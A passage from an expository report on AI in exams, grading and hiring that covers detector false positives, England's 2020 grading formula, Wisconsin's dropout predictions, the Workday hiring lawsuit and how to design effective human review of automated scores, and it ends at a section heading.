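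Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a greater risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. They asked the model to make the prose sound more human and to change at least something, so their flag rates may be too high for light grammar corrections, but the contrast with the humaniser is still large. The study also shows that a flag on recent writing is hard to interpret. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 15% of the originals from 2023–25, with rates of 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or the detector may be more likely to flag their style by mistake. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no record of who used AI.

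An investigator needs evidence of how the candidate produced the text. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's account of the work. An exam platform can record typing as it happens, and a record of 600 words pasted at once is more informative than a detector's score. The candidate may still have an explanation, such as approved dictation software that inserts a paragraph at a time.

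### Suspicious scores across a whole class

Evidence of cheating sometimes points to a group without showing who in it cheated. In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave 86 students a take-home midterm. They averaged 96 out of 100, and about 40 had perfect scores. After he announced that the final would be in person, 27 students dropped the course or missed the exam. The remaining 59 had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but averaged 48.8 on the final. The professor publicly concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission.

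Other people blamed nerves, a harder final or the larger class that a take-home exam had attracted. Topaz and Bahl tested these explanations by simulating classes in which they were true. If both exams measured the same students' ability, the correlation between the scores should have been about 0.4 to 0.7, even with a harder final and anxious students, but it was 0.06. Simulated classes resembled the real one only when students' midterm scores were almost unrelated to their final scores.

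Answers written by AI would have that effect, but so would a final that tested substantially different material, and the scores can't show which explanation is right. Topaz and Bahl also stress that the scores can't show which students used AI, if any did, and aren't enough on their own to justify punishing anyone.

They can justify a milder response. The professor had announced in advance that if the two sets of grades did not roughly match, he would void the midterm for everyone and count the final for 80% of the course. Voiding the midterm for everyone accuses nobody and requires evidence only that the exam had stopped measuring what students knew. However, an honest student who did well on the midterm still loses the benefit of it.

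### England's exam grades in 2020

Recommendations about people can go wrong on a larger scale than flags, because one formula may determine everyone's result. England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead predicted each A-level student's grade in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the predictions to be generous and wanted grades to keep their usual value, so it designed a formula to adjust the predictions.

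For a large class, the formula did not use the teachers' predicted grades. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted that pattern if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. In a school with 20 biology students and an adjusted pattern of 10% A, 30% B, 40% C, 15% D and 5% ungraded, the top two students would get an A, the next six a B, and so on down to the last student, who would fail even if the teachers had predicted a D.

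A brilliant student at that school could not get an A*, however well she would have done in an exam. The formula reproduced the school's past results, and schools with weak results tend to serve poorer areas, so it carried forward an existing inequality without using students' income or race.

Ofqual also considered the formula unreliable for very small classes, so it used teachers' predictions alone where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, and gave them partial weight up to about fifteen. This was a reasonable statistical decision, but small classes are more common in private schools, and the predictions were generous. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and 2.0 points in comprehensive schools.

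None of this was visible in the national averages. The overall pattern of grades looked much like earlier years, as Ofqual had designed the formula to ensure. Students received their results on 13 August. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way and let students have their teachers' grade if it was higher. By then universities had turned some of these students down and offered their places to others.

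Going back to teachers' judgement removed the formula's unfairness but introduced a different kind. It raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38% in 2020, which made the 2020 grades hard to compare with other years. It also favoured students whose teachers had been optimistic over those whose teachers had been strict.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

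People could at least compare the results of England's formula with a known standard. When a system recommends help, the organisation must also find out whether the help works, and few have tried. The best evidence comes from Wisconsin, which ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 students.

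Each year the system used more than 40 facts about every pupil in the middle grades, including test scores, family income, race and school size, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11% got the high-risk label. The state advised schools to attend to those pupils first but did not require it.

The predictions sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk.

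Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils whose estimates fell just above and just below the cut-off between the two labels. These pupils are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the high-risk label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should be the effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 2-point drop to a rise of nearly 12 points. An increase of 4.8 points would be a good result, but the data are also consistent with no effect. An earlier randomised trial of similar systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no change in the other outcomes it measured.

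One explanation is that labeling a student does not by itself help the student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. In terms of the cost rule, the state had good evidence about *p* and almost none about *s*.

Such a system is also harder to judge when it succeeds, because a prediction that a pupil will drop out looks wrong if the school then helps that pupil graduate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, uses school graduation systems as an example. Wisconsin retrained its models every year on recent cohorts, so the problem could carry over into later versions. If tutoring had worked and nobody had recorded it, the retrained model would have rated similar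 pupils as likely to graduate without help and given them a lower priority.

The scores also differed by race among pupils with the same actual chance of graduating. When that chance was 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. If it had used the same scores to keep pupils out of advanced classes, it would have disadvantaged White pupils. Because the action determines who is harmed by a gap in the scores, anyone checking fairness has to specify the action. Both groups' scores were also far too low. That hardly matters for ranking pupils, but a school that put the scores into the cost rule without correcting them would have treated a 20% risk of dropping out as 65% for White pupils and 40% for non-White pupils.

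Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each child. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, and within a school, the available data on individual pupils added little to predictions of who would drop out. The researchers calculate that choosing pupils for support by school and district alone would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach is also "much more actionable". A state can fund a struggling school without labelling any child in it. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers warn against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City.

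### Hiring filters and *Mobley v. Workday*

Wisconsin could at least see which pupils graduated, whatever their label, but an employer that filters applications with software sees only how well the people it hires perform.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 300 of them could do it well. A filter passes 100 applicants to interview, of whom 60 are capable. That is twice the rate in the whole pool, so the employer is pleased. But the filter has also rejected 240 capable people, and the employer's records will never show that these were mistakes. The employer also won't know if most of the 240 are over 50. When the supplier retrains the filter on the employer's successful staff, the rejected people are missing from that data too.

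The employer can find out by interviewing a random sample of the people the filter rejected, without telling interviewers who was rejected. In a sample of 50, it should expect about 13 capable people. It can then check whether capable older applicants turn up among the rejected more often than capable younger ones. These interviews take time, but analyzing the people hired cannot replace them.

A filter shared by many employers can also lead them all to reject the same applicant by mistake. Suppose a recruiter wrongly turns down a capable applicant 30% of the time. If ten recruiters at different firms make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten firms use the same filter, with the same 30% error rate, and it makes a mistake about her CV, every firm gets the same wrong result, so her chance of ten rejections is 30%. Real cases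 fall between these extremes, because firms set filters up differently and recruiters share some prejudices.

An American lawsuit raises similar questions. Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that four others told the court they had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost as many rejections, including automated emails for jobs whose requirements they met. They allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice screens out a protected group disproportionately and without adequate justification. The order provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim together.

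The case has survived several attempts to narrow it. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). A June ruling let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law, which leaves private lawsuits as the main way to bring such claims under federal law.

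No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider groups for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, that customers choose whether to switch on its matching features and how to configure them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

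Some of these arguments are reasonable. If employers configure the features differently, a single fault is less likely to affect all of them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications for most jobs fail anyway. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on. Nobody has made that comparison, and according to Workday the data handed over so far do not include applicants' ages.

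Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. A filter can still respond to facts correlated with them. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools considered employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which are more common among people who have had cancer. If so, someone who took a year off for treatment would lose interviews because of it, just as the biology student in England lost her A* because of earlier pupils' results.

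Whatever the court decides, the argument over who was scored points to a practical failing. An applicant who gets an automated rejection email can't tell whether a recruiter read her CV, a ranking put her 400th, or a simple rule screened her out for ticking the wrong box. Employers should keep a record of which features were on and what each one did to each application. Without that record, neither an unfairly rejected applicant nor a careful employer can prove their case.

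### Whether people would be fairer

Human readers may be no fairer than automatic rejection, although its critics often assume they would be. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written, and judge whether a person or AI had written each one. Shown one essay of each kind, an officer would have correctly identified the AI-written one about 70% of the time. Of the essays that officers thought were AI-written, GPTZero classed about a third as human. Those figures imply that officers suspected roughly a third of the human-written essays, a far higher false-positive rate than that of the commercial detectors.

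The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers allowed for the quality of the writing. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower among otherwise similar applicants. The office had no procedure for detecting or penalising AI use. If suspicion explains the difference, readers were acting on private cheating flags with a high error rate, and applicants who had written every word themselves could be marked down without being told of the suspicion or given a chance to respond.

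Recruiters also never learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and they can favour applicants who resemble earlier staff. The research on experts and formulas described earlier suggests that a tested rule often picks better employees than recruiters do, so replacing a filter with a hurried recruiter could easily make hiring worse.

A recruiter with an odd dislike affects only the applications they read, and the applicant can try elsewhere, whereas a faulty filter applies the same fault to every application until somebody notices. But the filter's faults are much easier to measure and correct. Perdomo and colleagues could plot the racial gap in Wisconsin because the system had stored a score for every pupil, and the state could have adjusted the scores. No equivalent record exists of what counsellors privately thought of the same pupils.

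### Actions that software may take by itself

People aren't reliably fairer than software, so the better reason to have a person review an action first is the harm it would do if the prediction were wrong. Software can reasonably act alone if the organisation can undo the action before it harms the candidate, or if the action benefits the candidate without disadvantaging anyone else.

| Action | Automatic? | Reason |
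|---|---|---|
| Save a recording and queue it for an investigator | Yes | An honest candidate loses nothing. |
| Give back time lost to a software fault | Yes | It restores what she was owed. |
| Offer optional tutoring | Yes, while places last | A student who doesn't need it can decline. |
| Invite an applicant to interview | Only if places are not limited | Otherwise someone else loses the place. |
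| Pause an exam | No | Restoring the minutes does not restore her concentration. |
| Withhold a result | No | She can't earn as a practitioner while she waits. |
| Put a pupil in a compulsory remedial class | No | The pupil loses another class and may not benefit. |
| Void a result or reject an applicant on an estimate | No | A wrong decision may cost a career, and the error may never come to light. |

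Favourable actions need some care, because inviting the top 100 of 1,000 applicants also rejects the other 900. In licensing, favourable actions can also affect outsiders. When the board releases the results of the 19,424 candidates whom the software did not flag, it lets through 20 cheats whose future clients bear the risk. Watching every recording would be out of proportion, but investigators should watch a few hundred chosen at random, which would also give the board some idea of how many cheats the software misses.

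Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on timing. England withdrew its 2020 grades after four days, but by then some students had lost their university places. A board can make more of its actions reversible by leaving time before they take effect, for example by finishing investigations before the promised results date.

Software may also reject an applicant because of a plain fact, such as her saying she has no nursing licence when the job legally requires one, provided it tells her why and lets her correct a mistake. An employer with 10,000 applications for ten posts has a harder problem, because nobody can consider every case properly. It can still hold the automatic rejections for a few days while recruiters read a random sample, and stop the batch if they find too many people they would have wanted to meet.

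## Making human review more than a signature

The review points, routing rules and investigations described so far rely on a reviewer who notices when the AI is wrong. In experiments, people who see a machine's answer first often fail to correct its mistakes, even with the evidence in front of them. A board has to design the reviewer's job so that an ordinary examiner can find the AI's errors, and then measure whether examiners do find them.

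### What it costs to check every score

Suppose the licensing board has examiners check all 20,000 essays with the engine's score on the screen. The engine got 1,280 results wrong. If the examiners catch 40% of these errors, they correct 512 and miss the other 768.

Checking every essay takes 1,667 hours at five minutes each. In the routing example, examiners marked only the 2,000 least certain essays, without using the engine's scores. This left 780 errors, almost the same number as checking every essay, and took about 330 hours, a fifth of the time.

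Checking takes only 167 hours at thirty seconds an essay. But an examiner who reads 250 words a minute would need four minutes to read a 1,000-word essay. In thirty seconds they would read only the first 125 words, so it's hard to believe they would still catch 40% of the errors.

The figure of 768 also depends on examiners never changing a correct result. If they wrongly overturn 3% of the engine's 18,720 correct results, they add 562 errors and correct only 512, so the board ends up with more errors than it would have had without the review.

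### Teachers who saw a wrong mark first

Automation bias can stop an examiner from looking for the engine's errors at all. An examiner who does look may still be affected by anchoring, starting from the engine's score and adjusting it too little. For example, an examiner who would have given an essay 62 unaided may settle on 59 after seeing the engine's 58. If the pass mark is 60, the candidate still fails even though the examiner changed the score.

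Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The work contained five answers, and a list showed which were right, so the teacher could find the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

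| The mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers were more willing to let a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the extra error at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 points. The unadjusted difference in averages is nearer 14%, so the label had a real but modest effect. It made no detectable difference for generous marks.

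The teachers' distance from the fair mark is more worrying. They only had to count correct answers, yet they ended up well away from it no matter who had supposedly given the 5. Anchoring probably explains much of this, but every group saw a 5 before marking, so some of the distance may come from the teachers' own judgment of the work. They were also further from the fair mark when the 5 was too generous, which matters to a licensing board because overly generous marks let unsafe practitioners through.

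The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give a board no reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers. The teachers were sceptical overall, with an average willingness to let AI grade of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, but this did not protect them much from the label's effect.

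The task was hypothetical, and the reward for finishing was a donation of half a euro to charity. Real examiners have more reason to be careful, but they also have to judge essays without a list of right answers, usually when they are tired and short of time.

### Recruiters who saw biased recommendations

A University of Washington study of hiring found that people followed a biased system very closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people had four minutes to read five applications for a job and choose three applicants to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a work history written for a different occupation. Participants chose first without AI, then with recommendations from a simulated system whose racial preference the researchers controlled.

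The figures below are for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner. The right-hand column is the estimated chance that a participant chose more White applicants than non-White ones.

| AI's behaviour | Share of AI recommendations favouring White applicants | People who favoured White applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
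| Moderate preference for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Recommends only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate preference for non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Without the system's recommendations, people showed almost no preference. They reproduced the system's bias nearly exactly when it was moderate and resisted only a little when it was extreme. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted their choices.

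The four main applicants were equally good, so a participant who used the AI to break a tie did not pick a worse employee. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reviewers will pass on a bias they can't see in a single file, but weaker evidence that they will accept a plainly bad recommendation. An employer can find that bias by counting recommendations by group across hundreds of applications.

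The study included an unqualified fifth applicant to check whether participants were paying attention. The AI never recommended him, yet participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%). Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials from the results. Professional recruiters may be more careful than these participants, who were members of the public working online, but the four-minute limit was meant to match how quickly real recruiters read.

 

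Evidence from other fields supports this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score, so it did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in those decisions.

### Rejecting good advice

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and disregard a useful system because they are sceptical of the technology or rely too heavily on common sense. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls this automation-distrust bias in *Task 5*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

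Reviewers make worse decisions when they reject good advice. In two recruitment experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen using information from AI-run interviews passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. Some of that gain presumably came from holding an extra interview, whoever ran it, but a recruiter who ignored the AI material and relied on the résumés would have lost the whole gain.

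To fix automation bias, a board therefore needs examiners who reject the engine's wrong scores and accept its correct ones, and telling them to distrust the engine won't achieve that.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, because a policy still promises that somebody will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system that it could not otherwise have defended. When the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the output.

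The licensing board could easily end up using human review to excuse a faulty scoring engine. Suppose the engine marks second-language writers too harshly. The board would have to fix it or stop using it if there were no reviewers, but with them it can announce that an examiner approves every result, even if those examiners have thirty seconds an essay and rarely change anything.

Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

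Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. They propose designing it better. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they divide it into layers. An examiner corrects individual scores, a specialist watches for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. On this view, if one overloaded examiner fails, the system needs the other layers, and the examiner needs a job that a person can do.

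Another reply comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Green also discusses. When a technical fault made the hotline's software show some wrong risk scores, staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had other information about each family to check the score against.

A board that abandons both the engine and its reviewers goes back to single examiners, who make plenty of errors themselves. Green's objection is strongest against a board that uses review as a reason not to fix a known fault.

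Both sides want evidence that oversight works, so they disagree less than they seem to. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework but say that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Until they do, Green's approach of testing reviewers before relying on them is safer for a high-stakes exam. The public vote he proposes would suit a state licensing board but is hard to imagine for a private employer.

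### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For an examiner checking scores, these requirements amount to five practical conditions.

The examiner needs to be able to mark the essay without help, and should know how this engine tends to fail. General warnings are unlikely to be enough. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that trainers have to show people "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray". The board could have examiners practise on a mix of essays that the engine scored correctly and incorrectly, and give them the answers afterwards.

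Of the conditions for meaningful review, time is the one boards are most likely to cut. A board should measure how long examiners take per essay when they are catching errors at an acceptable rate, and set the workload accordingly. If it can't afford the hours this requires, it should send examiners fewer essays.

Reviewers need the original evidence. An examiner who sees just the engine's summary of an essay can check only whether the score fits that summary. An investigator who sees only a ten-second clip, or a recruiter who sees a ranking without the applications behind it, is similarly limited. As in Allegheny, it also helps if reviewers have relevant facts the software lacked, such as a candidate's approved adjustments.

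Reviewers need authority to change the result before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Indian ration shops that relied on the Aadhaar biometric identity system. People went without food they were entitled to, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for refusing them. An examiner who can comment on a failing score but not change it is in much the same position as the shopkeepers.

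Finally, disagreeing with the system must not carry a penalty. The ICO warns that people may defer to a system because they fear being held liable for going against it. Small, routine delays can also be a penalty. If accepting a score takes one click and changing it takes a two-minute form, an examiner with a target of 120 essays an hour falls four essays behind with every override. The board should still check overrides for mistakes, but it should check acceptances in the same way.

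Researchers have put much work into explaining AI outputs to reviewers, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the design of the reviewer's job has received much less attention. Job design matters because even a clear explanation is of little use to an examiner who has no time to read the essay.

### Jisc's marking pilot

Jisc, a non-profit that supports UK universities and colleges with digital services, ran into several of these problems in a year-long pilot that began in 2025. According to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, 38 institutions took part. They tried specialised marking tools and general ones such as ChatGPT, and Jisc required a person to oversee any AI marking of students' work.

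Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two difficulties with reviewing AI feedback. The feedback looked like a complete evaluation, so it could steer educators who meant to review it critically. Educators could also end up only glancing at the work and the feedback before clicking "next". Institutions wanted AI to reduce workload, and an educator who checks everything thoroughly may save no time, so Jisc doesn't put cursory review down simply to laziness.

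In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Richard Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at Hult International Business School, imagines an instructor who reads fifty essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, for a total of 75,000 words of reading and 10,000 of writing. If AI drafts the feedback, a conscientious instructor still reads the 75,000 words and must also check the 10,000 words of feedback. This saves some time, because writing is slower than reading, but most of the work remains.

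Jisc found dual marking the most promising approach. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then uses those notes to correct the AI's draft. The educator concentrates on the overall quality of the work, while the AI goes through the criteria and writes up the detail. Graide, one of the tools, instead suggests comments based on what the same educator wrote about similar answers, so the educator checks whether it has applied their earlier judgements correctly.

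Tom Moule, who works on AI at Jisc, says in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort. That is a good reason for a university to use AI on coursework, but it helps the licensing board less, because the board mainly needs a mark and would save little by having AI write comments. Jisc considers the tools better suited to practice work than to assessments where the mark is the main concern.

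These findings come from community sessions, feedback forms and conversations. They describe problems that educators noticed, but do not measure how often anyone clicked "next" without reading.

### Comparing ways to design the review

The table compares five designs for the licensing board, using its 24 examiners. The hours for the first two come from the earlier marking and routing examples.

| Design | Main benefit | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
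|---|---|---|---|
| Mark before seeing the AI's score | Prevents anchoring on the first mark | 3,300 hours for all essays, 330 for 2,000 | Saves no time on the essays it covers |
| Reveal the AI's score only on disagreement | Catches slips by either marker | 3,700 hours for all essays, 1,200 for 6,000 | Misses errors that both make |
| Plant known errors | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | 50 hours for 25 per examiner | Planted errors may be too easy |
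| Rotate reviewers | Limits fatigue and one person's habits | Some retraining | Reviewers know each task less well |
| Require reasons for every decision | Makes accepting as much work as overriding | 333 hours at a minute each | Reasons may become a formula |

The most direct remedy is for examiners to mark before they see the engine's score, so that it can't anchor their judgment. The software has to enforce this by locking the examiner's mark before displaying the engine's, because a hurried examiner will otherwise look at the score first.

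In the routing designs where a second examiner settles disagreements, the first examiner never needs to see the engine's score. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026), whose models had marked psychology assignments, similarly suggest using AI as a "second pair of eyes" and sending work to another person when the two marks differ widely.

When the marks disagree, a second examiner who sees neither mark is a better judge than the first examiner. Showing the first examiner the engine's score and asking them to think again brings back anchoring. Even a neutral message such as "please reconsider" reveals the engine's result when the only possible results are pass and fail. The board should also mix some undisputed essays into the second examiner's pile, so that receiving an essay does not suggest that something is wrong with its marking.

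Planted errors are essays whose correct marks the board already knows, shown with a false engine score. The board has to keep these false scores out of the results database. Some false scores should be too high and some too low, since the Greek teachers handled the two differently, and some should be close to the pass mark. A high catch rate will mean very little if every planted error is as obvious as Wilson's unqualified applicant.

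Twenty-five planted errors are too few to measure one examiner's catch rate precisely. An examiner who catches 10 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 21% to 61%. Across all 24 examiners, the 600 planted errors would measure the team's rate to within about four percentage points. The board should tell examiners that it plants errors and how often the real engine is wrong. Otherwise, seeing so many mistakes could lead them to reject good scores.

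Rotating examiners between marking and checking has the weakest evidence behind it, but it costs little. An examiner might spend the morning marking essays from scratch and the afternoon checking AI scores. If the board assigns essays at random, it can also compare examiners fairly.

Reasons are most useful when they refer to the essay. An examiner could write "I agree with the score" about any essay, but would have to do some reading to write "she identifies the deadline but advises the client to sue anyway." A language model can also write specific reasons, so the board should check a few against the essays. Writing reasons for 1,000 acceptances would take about 17 hours at a minute each, so the board could ask for them on every override but only a random 5% of acceptances, chosen after the examiner has decided.

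### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. It is easy to collect, so managers and regulators like to ask for it. On its own it says little, because it combines good overrides with bad ones:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *w* is the share of right outputs that they change. The table shows five imaginary reviewers checking all 20,000 of the board's pass and fail results.

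| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right results overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1,280 |
| Catches 40%, overturns nothing wrongly | 512 | 0 | 2.6% | 768 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly overturns 3% | 512 | 562 | 5.4% | 1,330 |
| Overrides at random | 82 | 1,198 | 6.4% | 2,396 |
| Makes no mistakes | 1,280 | 0 | 6.4% | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same override rate. The third reviewer overrides the engine twice as often as the second but leaves more errors than the engine made alone.

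A change rate near zero is just as ambiguous. Reviewers might change 0.2% of results because the engine gets only 0.2% wrong and they catch every error, or because they are barely checking the present engine, which gets 6.4% wrong. The random sample that examiners mark unaided can show which explanation is right. If it suggests that about 6% of results are wrong, the reviewers are missing nearly all of the errors.

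As with overruling a formula, review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. With the present engine and a 40% catch rate, review adds more errors than it removes if examiners overturn more than 2.7% of correct results. If a better engine is wrong only 2% of the time, that limit drops to 0.8%.

A board should never set a target for overrides, because examiners can meet it by changing correct scores. Green warns against treating frequent overrides as proof of good oversight, and points to judges whose departures from risk scores made outcomes worse.

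*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a planned trial, registered in October 2025, that will measure overrides and "accuracy-conditioned uptake", which is how readily teachers accept AI advice when it is good and when it is bad. The licensing board would get the same two figures by giving reviewers both planted errors and correctly scored essays.

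A careful check of a sample gives a baseline for how often reviewers can be expected to change scores. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), a test of software that marks programming exercises, people checked all 277 of the AI's scores and changed 95 (34%). The model is now old, but if tutors using that version had reported changing 2% of scores, the most likely explanation would have been that they weren't checking.

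Reviewers can also miss an error that is small and always in the same direction. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's marks for 20 handwritten exam papers correlated at 0.97 with a human marker's, but were on average 0.68 marks higher on an exam worth 20. An examiner reviewing a single paper would probably accept the extra two-thirds of a mark as a matter of opinion, so the override rate would stay low. Yet the same error could lift every student just below a grade boundary over it. Somebody has to compare the average AI and human marks to find the error, and then correct the engine.

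Hiring decisions often have no agreed right answer, so an employer may be unable to plant test cases with known answers, but it can still compare what the AI recommended with what recruiters did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender fairness at the Danish job portal Jobindex, separates the AI's list of candidates, the recruiters' choices from that list, and the candidates recruiters then found through their own searches. This can show at which stage a gender gap appears. But Jobindex recruiters decide for each job whether to look at the recommendations, so a difference between jobs handled with and without AI may come from the jobs themselves.

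### Keeping examiners able to mark

A reviewer needs to know what a good score would be to recognise a bad one. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that automation bias among experts is limited because they still have the skills to detect errors. If examiners spend years approving scores, those skills may weaken. The ICO calls this "out-of-loop syndrome", in which people lose the ability to do the task they have automated, so they cannot respond when the system fails.

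Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology at the University of Surrey, similarly warns of a risk to "the craft of feedback" in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*. None of these warnings measures how fast examiners lose skill. The danger is probably greatest for new examiners, who may never learn to mark unaided.

The licensing board can guard against this at little extra cost because it already needs people to mark a random sample of 2,000 essays to monitor the engine. If 24 examiners share the sample, each will mark about 83 essays a year without help, which amounts to 14 hours of practice. Senior examiners can mark some of the same essays and discuss the differences with newer colleagues. If an examiner's marks drift from the panel's from one year to the next, that is evidence that the practice is not enough.

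When the board retrains the engine, it should also use its record of which examiners saw the engine's score before marking, so that it can select only the marks given unaided. Otherwise the new engine will learn partly from the old one's scores, and its agreement with examiners will look better than it is.

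## Monitoring, appeals and correcting errors after results are issued

In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that pupils' essays did not match the scores the state had given them. The essays were from the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests, in which AI scores most essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of them. Two seemed to be off by one or two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

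After Lowell alerted the state, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged rescoring. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. The essays came from 145 districts, an average of about ten per district, although the state gave an average of one or two students per district, which does not match its totals. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, which could mean that the scoring engine made errors or that other software corrupted the essays before they reached it.

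### Why a 10% check missed 1,400 essays

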